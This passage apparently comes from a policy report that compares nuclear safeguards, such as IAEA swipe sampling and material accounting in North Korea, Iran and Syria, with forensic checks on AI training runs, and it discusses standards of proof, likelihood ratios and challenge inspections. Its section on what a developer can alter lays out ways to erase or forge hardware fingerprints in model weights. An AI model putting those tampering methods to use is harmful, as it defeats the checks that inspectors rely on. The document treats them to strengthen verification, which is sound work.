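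The samples gave the IAEA a reason to look further. After member states supplied intelligence about two camouflaged sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones, to take samples there. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea refused because the sites were military and the agency had used information from a third party. The IAEA replied that it could not ignore the information because its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration.

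In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The board based that finding on North Korea's refusal to allow access. It found that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had gone to weapons, not that North Korea had hidden any.

The best remaining evidence was lost a year later, when North Korea unloaded the larger reactor too quickly for the IAEA to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions. The IAEA had wanted to check whether those rods had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead, but inspectors turned them down because nobody could tell where in the reactor those rods had been. A deal in June 1994 froze the programme without settling the question of past plutonium. North Korea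 left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Swipe sampling after Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. The IAEA had been checking the material Iraq declared and had missed the rest. According to a history from PNNL, a US government laboratory, the cases of Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA also made environmental sampling a regular tool, and by early 1997 it had certified laboratories in four member states to analyse the samples.

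Any plant that handles uranium releases some dust, however careful its staff are. Inspectors wipe surfaces with 10-by-10-centimetre cotton cloths (interview in Spectroscopy, 2025). A laboratory can then study single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Its instrument knocks atoms loose from a particle with a beam of charged atoms, then sorts the loosened atoms by mass so that analysts can measure the proportion of each isotope.

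Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched. Suppose a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 36%. Measuring the whole cloth would give an average of 0.75%, which looks like very slight enrichment. Particle analysis could find the one highly enriched particle. Laboratories also measure whole cloths because that method is more sensitive to the total amount of material.

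The IAEA removes country and location names from each sample before sending it to laboratories in member states, including Russia and the United States. It also mixes in blind quality-control samples of known composition. Its laboratories analyse over 400 samples a year and had received about 15,000 from 84 countries when the IAEA described the programme. Even so, *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) called for more laboratories.

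### Iran's imported centrifuges

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building enrichment plants at Natanz. It said it had developed the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes, from public information and had not tested them with nuclear material. Inspectors took baseline swipe samples at the pilot plant that spring, before Iran put any uranium into it, and laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in them.

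The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records Iran's explanation that the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. That explanation forced Iran to give up its claim that the programme was home-grown, and its officials now said they had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

Inspectors also wanted to sample a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iran refused until August, and by then it had altered the building considerably. The inspectors' swipe samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

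Although Iran had been lying about the workshop, its account of the particles could still be true. To check that account, the IAEA needed something to compare the particles with. In May 2005 another member state sent it centrifuge components, and the agency's laboratory finished analysing swipes from them in August. That September, the IAEA reported that the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* credited Pakistan's cooperation. Early the next year, the IAEA (2006) was still looking for the source of the remaining particles.

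The agency also dated plutonium from Iranian experiments, and it seemed younger than the 12 to 16 years Iran had declared. Iran then said that it had purified the solutions in 1995 and 1998. Purification removes the americium that builds up as plutonium decays, so a recent date can indicate either recent purification or recent production.

In November 2003 the IAEA listed many failures by Iran to report nuclear material and facilities, but said it had no evidence to date that they were related to a weapons programme. Its board reported the country to the UN Security Council in 2006 and voted to do so again on 9 September 2026, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. By then inspectors had even less information. Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'daki nükleer tesislerin durumu hakkında bilgi sahibi olmadıklarını söyledi* quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that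 the agency lost track of the uranium at sites that the United States and Israel attacked in June 2025.

### Syria's buried reactor

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in 2007. Inspectors sampled the site in June 2008 and found particles of processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel, according to the IAEA (2011). The IAEA (2009) reported that Syria's declared stock included no uranium of that type.

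Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. That was hard to believe, because uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Syria also told the IAEA (2010) that it had disposed of the debris and so could not let inspectors examine it. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor, according to SpaceWar, but Syria kept denying it.

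The question stayed open until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Earlier that year, Syria did let inspectors take samples at three related locations. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* reports that one location yielded many uranium particles, some consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

In August 2026 Syria's new government took inspectors to a hidden store, Karacaoğlu and Karaahmet (2026) report in *Suriye'nin Deyrizor ilinde devrik rejimden kalma "birkaç ton nükleer madde" bulundu*. The store held about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The IAEA then established that Assad's government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds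 Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA's board took Syria's non-compliance off its agenda on 9 September, Jairoudieh (2026) reports in *IAEA board removes Syria nuclear non-compliance item from agenda*.

The first samples had given inspectors a correct lead 18 years earlier. But the inspectors could not tell from a few particles that Syria had 73 tons of uranium, or where it was.

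### Counting what is missing

To detect missing quantities, the IAEA relies on accounting. For each plant and period, it calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA's standard agreement therefore requires the agency to report the limits of accuracy along with the amount.

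Those limits matter a great deal at a large plant. Suppose one handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error of the balance is 1%, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors can't raise the alarm until about 132 kilograms are unaccounted for. A theft would have to reach about 263 kilograms for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it this way. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so it also uses cameras, seals and frequent visits.

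Comparing a model's estimated compute with its developer's declared chips works like nuclear material accounting, except that the errors multiply instead of adding up. It is also far less precise. Nuclear accountants worry about errors of 1%, while a compute estimate can be wrong by a factor of three.

A state can also hide material in its declared losses. Iran wrote off uranium as lost and later admitted that it had used some of it in unreported experiments, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report.

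| Material | Declared as lost | What Iran had done with some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium oxide | 13.1 of 50 kg | Put about 6.9 kg in a reactor and separated plutonium from part of it |
| Natural uranium ore concentrate | 45 of 85 kg processed | Made about 12.2 kg of uranium oxide for further experiments |
| Uranium tetrafluoride | 9.4 of 402 kg | Made 6.5 kg of the gas that centrifuges use |
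| Uranium gas | 1.9 of 1,005 kg | Tested centrifuges with it, after blaming leaky valves |

An AI developer could similarly attribute the chip-hours of a secret training run to failed experiments or to answering users' requests. Inspectors should be suspicious of any large category of compute use that leaves no product, and ask for logs from a random sample of its jobs.

Iran denied making uranium tetrafluoride until a waste sample disproved its account. Laboratories found a depleted form of the compound in the sample in July 2003, and Iran admitted the experiments the next month. Inspectors with only the accounting records would have seen nothing more than an unusually wasteful laboratory. Similarly, a Blackwell fingerprint in a released model could reveal that a chip register is false even if its totals add up.

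### What a developer can alter

Isotopes are much harder to tamper with than model weights. Nobody can change the half-life of plutonium-241, and ordinary chemistry hardly affects the proportions of isotopes in a sample. To change those proportions, a state has to enrich the material, irradiate it or blend it with something else. A developer can edit a model's weights directly before publishing them.

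A developer could easily overwrite the rows for unused tokens, which hold the clearest hardware fingerprint, with new random numbers. It could also plant a false trace by calculating the starting values that an H100 would produce and writing those in instead. The other weights would still carry traces of the true starting values, so a careful analyst might notice the mismatch. A developer that planned ahead could avoid this problem by generating all the starting weights on a CPU.

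Other traces, such as the number of active parameters or a model's resemblance to its parent, are harder to change. Inspectors should therefore rely most on the traces that are hardest to fake, and treat a fingerprint in unused rows as good evidence only when the developer had no reason to tamper with it.

Weights also don't show when training began. Analysts can estimate when plutonium was last purified, but a model's starting values look the same whether the developer generated them last week or two years ago. The most recent events a model can accurately describe can show only that training continued after a certain date.

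### Innocent contamination and missing quantities

A company that builds on another developer's model inherits that model's fingerprint, much as Iran's imported centrifuge parts at Natanz carried uranium dust from their previous owner. In both cases the trace is real, but an inspector would be wrong to assume that the current owner produced it.

Testing the explanation can be much faster with models than with nuclear material. The IAEA waited almost two years for components to compare with the particles found in Iran, while the AWM lineage test takes under 30 seconds if the supposed parent model is public. If the parent is unpublished, investigators will need its owner's help, as the IAEA needed Pakistan's.

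Iran's case also shows why inspectors should continue investigating after part of an explanation checks out. Its account of the imported parts was largely true, but Iran had still enriched uranium in secret. Similarly, a developer could truthfully say that it started from a public model while hiding a large run of further training.

Inspectors in North Korea could not tell whether it had separated grams or kilograms of plutonium, and chips pose the same problem, since a developer with one Blackwell chip could leave the same fingerprint as a developer with 3,000. Waste samples and fuel rods could have helped the inspectors narrow the range. For a model, inspectors could use chip logs and checkpoints, and verify them by repeating parts of the run, as Shavit proposed. A few checkpoints chosen by the developer, with no proof of their place in the run, would be of little use, like the fuel rods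 in the pond once their positions in the reactor were lost.

### Who chooses the sample

IAEA inspectors choose which surfaces in a plant to swipe for samples, and the operator can't be sure of having cleaned every one. Iran altered the Kalaye workshop before it allowed swipe samples, and the laboratories still found enriched uranium particles. A developer can take as long as it likes to remove suspicious traces from a model before publishing it. Finding no such traces in a model is therefore weaker evidence against undeclared training than finding nothing in swipe samples from a site the inspectors chose.

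Inspectors gain an advantage once a model is public, because the developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Syria, by contrast, could remove the debris from Dair Alzour before inspectors arrived. If analysts invent a better test in 2028, they can run it on models from 2026. Inspectorates should keep verified copies of every major open-weight model for that purpose, even those that raise no suspicion now.

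### Error rates and exact copies

A nuclear laboratory can show how often it gets known samples right, because it measures certified reference materials and the IAEA sends it blind tests. Model forensics has no comparable reference materials or blind tests. DePue's check of the hardware fingerprint on 24 models was useful, but it was not blind, because the models' developers had already published the correct answers.

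Blind tests would also be harder to run with models than with nuclear samples. The IAEA can anonymise a cotton swipe by removing its label, but an analyst can identify a published model from its weights within minutes. The organisers would therefore need unpublished models, including some with forged traces.

Model forensics has one clear advantage over nuclear forensics in that its evidence is easier to share. A swipe holds a limited amount of dust, and analysis uses some of it up. The IAEA's agreement with North Korea also barred it from publishing most of what it learned from inspections, so outsiders couldn't check the measurements. Copies of a model's weights are identical and free, so any number of laboratories can examine the same evidence, including laboratories in the accused state.

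When other laboratories can repeat an analysis, a simple mistake or an invented result is much easier to expose. Repetition does not protect against a flaw in the method, because every laboratory that runs the same program on the same file will get the same wrong answer. For example, repeating DePue's original search would only have confirmed the match with Blackwell's layout. It took a test on a different chip to show that some AMD chips can imitate that layout.

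## What standard of proof a forensic finding can meet

Asking a company for its training logs requires much less certainty than imprisoning an exporter. Legal systems have named standards of proof between these two levels, and a forensic finding that meets one may fall well short of the next.

| Standard | Rough meaning | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Something worth checking | Analysts and inspectors deciding where to look |
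| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, which the investigator can state, point to a breach | Police stopping a suspect, agencies opening a formal inquiry |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Civil courts, and most US agencies when they impose fines |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | US courts in serious civil matters such as fraud |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No sensible innocent explanation remains | Criminal courts |

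US lawyers call the balance of probabilities the "preponderance of the evidence". The US government applies a test close to reasonable suspicion when it adds a foreign company to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

A standard of proof applies to a particular claim, so an investigator can sometimes meet a high standard by claiming less. Forensic scientists ask separately where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether that was an offence. A Blackwell fingerprint can be very strong evidence that a Blackwell chip generated a model's starting weights. It is weaker evidence that the developer trained the model on Blackwell chips, and nearly useless for showing that a particular supplier knowingly broke export law, which a prosecutor would usually have to prove.

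### Disputes between states

A treaty on AI training could send disputes to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears cases between states. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) explains that the court has no written standard of proof and chooses one flexibly. Judge Rosalyn Higgins saw general agreement that a graver charge needs stronger evidence.

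The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence, its highest standard of proof, for charges of exceptional gravity. According to *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023), the court applied that standard to every element of the genocide claims brought by Bosnia and Croatia. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case, the court held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it.

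The closest precedent for a hardware fingerprint is probably an International Court of Justice case about sea mines. In 1988 a US frigate struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. It later told the court that mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching other Iranian mines. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The serial numbers were good evidence that the mines were Iranian, but the court wasn't satisfied that Iran had laid the one that hit the ship.

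Britain did better in the court's first case, which Britain brought against Albania after two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Britain couldn't prove who had laid them. Because Albania controlled the territory and the evidence in it, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Naval experts visited the coast and reported that lookouts there would have seen anyone laying mines. In 1949 the court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

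An inspectorate is in much the same position as Britain, because the accused state holds the chip logs. Like Britain, it could make a narrower claim. It could allege only that the state left chips out of its register, which is easier to show than what the state did with them.

A grave charge can be proved by inference if there is enough other evidence. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the first such finding against a state in the court's 80 years, according to AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026). In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges looked for genocidal intent in a pattern that included hate speech, selective attacks on Rohingya villages and the resettlement of other communities on the land. In earlier cases, the court had accepted such a pattern as proof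 only if intent was the only reasonable inference from it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) describes explicit efforts within the court to change that approach.

The judges also considered how much weight to give reports by outside investigators and what to make of Myanmar's failure to co-operate. Both issues would come up if one state accused another on the basis of model forensics. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the court said it would be cautious about evidence from a single source or prepared specially for the case. The Blackwell findings currently come from a single source.

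It isn't clear that the court would treat an undeclared training run as a charge of exceptional gravity. If the treaty described such a run as a threat to human survival, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, the accused state would have a good argument for the highest standard of proof. A treaty should therefore set its own, lower standards for early steps such as questions and inspections.

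### What courts ask of a new method

In a US federal court, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence at all. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, whoever calls the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the court decide a disputed fact
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
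- the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five questions judges can ask about a method's reliability, none of them decisive alone: whether anyone has tested it, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for carrying it out, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether specialists generally accept it.

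The hardware fingerprint would do well on testing, since it matched the disclosed hardware of all 24 models checked and two of those matches were confirmed on physical chips. It would do worse on the other criteria for admitting expert evidence. Unemployment Labs published the report itself, there is no agreed procedure for the search, and the method is too new to be generally accepted. The AWM lineage test has at least been reviewed for a major conference. Neither method has an error rate from a blind test. A judge might still admit evidence from both, especially if the expert claimed no more than the tests support.

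A court can admit evidence without accepting it as true. Even in a criminal trial, the judge uses the balance of probabilities to decide whether to admit evidence, while the jury must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, admits almost anything the parties submit and then decides how much weight each item deserves.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

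Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, including those who use AI tools. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who sees a gap in the rules for witnesses who aren't experts. No evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

The same could happen in a distillation case. An investigator might testify that a Chinese model identified itself as Claude, without knowing how often models do that for innocent reasons. An export agent might run a lineage tool and read out the score.

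The federal judiciary proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap and invited comments on it from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, while some saw no problem to solve yet. In May the committee revised the draft instead of sending it forward. The new version covers "artificial intelligence". It would require the party using the evidence to notify its opponent, and would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its result.

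That draft has not become law and may never. The committee that oversees the process took no action in June and sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

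Bellin would instead treat an AI system's statement like a remark a person made outside court. The rule against hearsay, which has many exceptions, generally bars witnesses from repeating such remarks as proof that they are true. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules would help, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

For most forensic findings the delay makes little difference, because a party would call an expert and Rule 702 would apply. The committee's notes on the draft are still a useful guide to the objections a defence lawyer would raise. A judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others could reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators had examined it, and whether the opposing party could get access to it. A lawyer defending the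 developer of a trillion-parameter model would first point out that AWM's test set had no base model above about 70 billion parameters.

A companion draft on deepfakes would require a party alleging forgery to first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe it. Only then would the other side have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. A similar rule would also suit claims of forged traces in model weights, because a developer could not defeat a fingerprint merely by pointing out that somebody might have planted it.

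### Likelihood ratios and base rates

How convincing a finding should be depends partly on how common violations are. To update a belief after a finding, an analyst multiplies the odds by the finding's likelihood ratio:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an inspectorate screens 1,000 developers, of whom 20 (2%) have undeclared runs. Its test flags 80% of the violators and 4% of everyone else, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 4, or 20. It flags 16 violators and about 39 innocent developers, so only 29% of the flagged developers have undeclared runs.

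With a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, the ratio would be 1,000, and the test would wrongly flag about one innocent developer. The probability that a flagged developer had an undeclared run would then be about 95%. People who hear that a finding is a thousand times more likely if the accused is guilty tend to conclude that the probability of guilt is 99.9%, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

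The same calculation can start from the certainty a standard requires and give the ratio needed to reach it. Of these standards, courts attach a percentage only to the balance of probabilities, so the percentages used here for the others are illustrative.

| Standard | Assumed probability | Ratio needed if 2% are violators | Ratio needed if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 20% | 12 | 1 |
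| Balance of probabilities | 50% | 49 | 4 |
| Clear and convincing | 80% | 196 | 16 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 931 | 76 |

If an agency examines only developers it already has reason to suspect, the base rate of undeclared training among them is higher, so much weaker forensic evidence can meet the same standard of proof. But the agency can't then cite its original reason for suspicion as further support for the finding, because the base rate already includes it.

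### Chance and wrong assumptions

Even the least striking of the six Blackwell models had a best match of 49 sigma. Random numbers would produce a match that strong about once in 10^523 tries, and searching trillions of combinations barely changes that. It would be easy to conclude that the likelihood ratio is also astronomically large, but the ratio depends on every way the same match could arise without a Blackwell chip:

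chance of a false match ≈ chance of a lucky match + chance that an assumption is wrong

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something else, such as an unusual setup of another company's chips, produced the same layout. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 100, so the match could raise an initial probability of 2% to at most 67%. That limit holds even for a match of 1,385 sigma, because a stronger match makes coincidence less likely but doesn't reduce the 1% chance of another cause.

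Investigators can raise the ratio by testing the assumption, as Unemployment Labs did when it ruled out AMD's chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If such tests cut the remaining doubt from 1% to 0.1%, the ratio could rise to 1,000.

For example, German police spent years hunting a woman whose DNA had turned up in samples from about 40 crime scenes, including that of the 2007 murder of a police officer in Heilbronn. The matches were genuine, but in 2009 investigators realised that the DNA belonged to a worker involved in making the cotton swabs they had used to collect the samples.

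### Where each kind of evidence stands

The placements below are rough judgments based on each method's error rates and known weaknesses. They apply when the analyst has a verified copy of the model and no other evidence except the developer's declarations.

| Evidence | Claim it supports best | Highest standard for that claim | Standard for undeclared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage match from weights | One model descends from another | Clear and convincing | Lead |
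| Hardware fingerprint, reproduced on a physical chip and with AMD ruled out | This type of chip generated the starting weights | Clear and convincing, once another group confirms it | Reasonable suspicion |
| Hardware fingerprint without those checks | The same | Balance of probabilities | Lead |
| Compute estimate with a proven token count | The final run exceeded a certain size | Clear and convincing, if the margin is wide | Balance of probabilities |
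| Compute estimate with a guessed token count | The same | Balance of probabilities, if the margin is wide | Lead or reasonable suspicion |
| Capability anomaly | The model is better than its declared compute explains | Balance of probabilities | Lead |
| Resemblance between outputs | The two models share ancestry or training data | Reasonable suspicion | Lead |

Lineage matching can meet the highest standard of proof because there are few explanations other than shared descent for two models' weights to match. Combined with documents or an admission, as in the miqu case, a match might satisfy a criminal court. But descent from another model is usually legal, so a match is more often useful for clearing a developer or dividing the compute correctly between two developers.

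The hardware fingerprint is nearly as strong as evidence for a narrow claim about which type of chip was used. A Blackwell match is only a lead if the chip register is incomplete, but if the register is complete and lists no Blackwells, the match is a specific fact that the state has to explain.

Of these findings, only a compute estimate directly measures the size of a training run, so it comes closest to proving that a developer exceeded a training limit. If the developer's own records establish the token count, the remaining disputes are mostly about post-training compute and how much computation the declared chips could have done. If the analyst guessed the token count, the estimate can support a strong conclusion only when even its low end is far above the limit.

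A capability anomaly is the weakest of the main kinds. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, its likelihood ratio was only 1.7.

### When several findings agree

An analyst can multiply the ratios of independent findings. Suppose a hardware mismatch has a ratio of 20, a compute estimate 5 and a capability anomaly 1.7. Their combined ratio is 170, which would raise a belief from 2% to 78%, almost enough for the clear and convincing standard in the table above.

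But a single innocent fact could produce all three. A developer might have built its model on an unpublished one licensed from another company. The model would inherit the other company's hardware fingerprint. An analyst who assumed that the developer had trained it from scratch would overestimate the compute the developer used, and the model would look too capable for the compute the developer did use. If just 3% of innocent developers had done this, the combined ratio could not exceed about 33, and the probability would be about 40%.

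Investigators should therefore run lineage tests before multiplying findings together, although these tests can't identify a parent model that isn't in the library. They should also look for less obvious overlaps. If two estimates use the same token count, an error in that count will affect both. Hardware matches for two models that share their starting weights, as Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro appear to, count as only one match.

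Evidence from outside the model is more valuable for this reason. An error in a cloud company's bill is unrelated to an error in a fingerprint search. If a bill for undeclared chips had a likelihood ratio of 50 and the hardware mismatch had a ratio of 20, their product would be 1,000, enough to raise the investigator's belief from 2% to 95%. The investigator would still have to check that the bill and the fingerprint concerned the same chips, and that the same informant hadn't prompted both inquiries.

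### How the field could earn more trust

A method's error rate is hard to dispute once enough tests with known answers have measured it. If a method makes no false matches in *n* such tests, analysts can be 95% confident that its false-match rate is below about 3/*n*. If it also detects nearly every real case, that sets a floor under its likelihood ratio:

| Tests without a false match | False-match rate could still be | Ratio is at least |
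|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 8 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Only models started on other chips can test for a false Blackwell match, so the relevant number for the hardware fingerprint is lower than 24. The fingerprint's real ratio could still be 8 or higher, because regenerating hundreds of rows bit for bit on a physical chip is strong evidence that test counts don't reflect. But an expert who cited a ratio of 1,000 in court would have to defend it by reasoning about how chips work, because the test record alone could not support it.

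An inspectorate could make more known-answer models itself. Most would be cheap, since even a small model trained briefly carries the fingerprint, but a few would have to be large because a long run erases more of the starting values. The inspectorate should also include unusual hardware setups and forged traces, or its test would miss the errors that matter most in a real dispute.

Blind tests prevent analysts from steering towards the answer they expect, which is also a danger when one analyst checks another's work. In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after matching his fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings. Several FBI examiners confirmed the match, already knowing their colleague's conclusion, and a court-appointed expert also confirmed it. Spanish police then identified the print as another man's. A team replicating a hardware-fingerprint analysis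 should therefore not know which chip the first team identified.

Publishing the code lets critics look for hidden assumptions that repeating the analysis can't reveal, but it also lets developers practise removing the trace. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by keeping newer tests confidential until it needed them in a case, then giving the code to the accused and to neutral experts. It should not ask anyone to accept a serious accusation based on a test that only its own staff have seen.

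Before publication, the accused developer should receive the file hashes, the code, the matching seed and thread count, and the known error rate, and have a chance to reply. A developer can often clear up a mistake quickly, for example by producing a licence for the parent model or a contract for rented chips. Investigators should be careful about treating silence as evidence of guilt. If 90% of violators would refuse to show their logs, but 45% of innocent companies would also refuse to protect trade secrets, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If a neutral examiner could read the logs in confidence, fewer innocent companies would have a reason to refuse. If only 9% of them refused, the ratio would rise to 10.

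## Using a forensic finding to demand a challenge inspection

A forensic finding can give an inspectorate reasonable suspicion, but inspectors can enter a data centre in another country only if that country has agreed to it. Chemical and nuclear treaties contain such agreements, which differ in the evidence an accuser needs, who can stop the inspection and how quickly it starts.

### How existing treaties turn suspicion into a visit

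| | Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | Nuclear test ban: on-site inspection | IAEA: special inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from monitoring stations, a state's own technical intelligence, or both | The state's information is inadequate |
| **Who starts it** | Any member state | Any member state | The agency |
| **Who decides** | It goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object within 12 hours | 30 of 51 council members must approve within 96 hours | The agency and the state, by agreement |
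| **Speed** | 12 hours' notice, then access within 108 hours of arrival | Arrival within six days of the request | No fixed deadline |
| **Longest visit** | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | 60 days, with a possible 70 more | No fixed limit |

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one party to a treaty demands of another it suspects of a breach. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or undeclared. Members should first try to settle the matter by asking the other state, which then has 10 days to answer, but they may skip this step. The request must state the rule at issue and the information behind the suspicion. The convention sets no standard of proof for that information.

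Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on the convention's 41-member Executive Council, so an abstention helps the accuser. The members voting to stop it must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

Five days can pass between a state receiving notice of a challenge inspection and an inspector entering the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the annex with the detailed rules, gives the state 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, 36 hours after that to take them to the site, and another 72 hours to negotiate the site's boundary.

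The test ban treaty requires more of the accuser. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the accused state has 72 hours to explain itself before the council votes. Here an abstention helps the accused, because 22 members can block the visit by withholding approval. The treaty's protocol, in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, requires the accuser to give the estimated place and time of the explosion, with margins of error, and all the data behind the request. In return, inspectors can search up to 1,000 square kilometres.

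Nobody has been able to use these rules, because the treaty takes effect only when all 44 listed states have ratified it, and some have not. Floyd (2024), in *Statement From CTBTO Executive Secretary Dr Robert Floyd*, told the UN Security Council that an on-site inspection can confirm beyond any doubt whether an explosion was nuclear, but the world can't get that certainty until the treaty enters into force.

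The IAEA can seek a special inspection without evidence of a breach. Under its model safeguards agreement, in FAS's copy, it can do so if the information the state has provided, including any explanations, is not adequate for the agency to do its job. But the agency must consult the state first, and it needs the state's agreement to visit places outside the routine inspections. If they disagree and the matter is urgent, the IAEA's board can call on the state to act at once. It can't force the state to comply, as North Korea's refusal in 1993 showed.

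### Managed access

An inspected state usually has secrets unrelated to the suspected breach. Managed access rules let it hide those secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. In a chemical weapons inspection, the state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether banned chemicals are present. It can also offer random access, in which inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms to enter. If the state restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

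The test ban treaty lets a state declare up to 50 square kilometres of restricted sites, each no larger than four. Inspectors can place instruments at the edge of a restricted site. They can ask to send a few people in if they show that they can't do the work from outside, but the state has the final say on access. The Additional Protocol for nuclear safeguards allows similar arrangements.

An AI treaty could not copy these rules unchanged. Computers are usually incidental to what inspectors want to know at a chemical plant, but they hold most of the evidence in an AI inspection, so a right to log them off would let the state withhold nearly all of it.

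### Why states have hardly used these rights

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The United States has accused other members of breaches without requesting one. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed sites it linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. An inspection might have settled that question, whereas bombing a site destroys evidence.

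By 2010 the IAEA had attempted only two special inspections, one in North Korea and one in Romania, according to Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. Romania's new government had itself requested the visit after discovering undeclared experiments by the former regime, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). Heinonen, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, traces some of the reluctance to use special inspections to a decision by its board that they should take place "in rare occasions only". Some people took this to mean that the agency need never use them.

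Heinonen wanted a special inspection in Syria, where inspectors had already found uranium particles. Syria's hidden store of uranium came to light almost 16 years later. An inspection in 2010 might not have found it, since Syria could have refused or shown inspectors the wrong places, but a refusal would have given the board something definite to act on.

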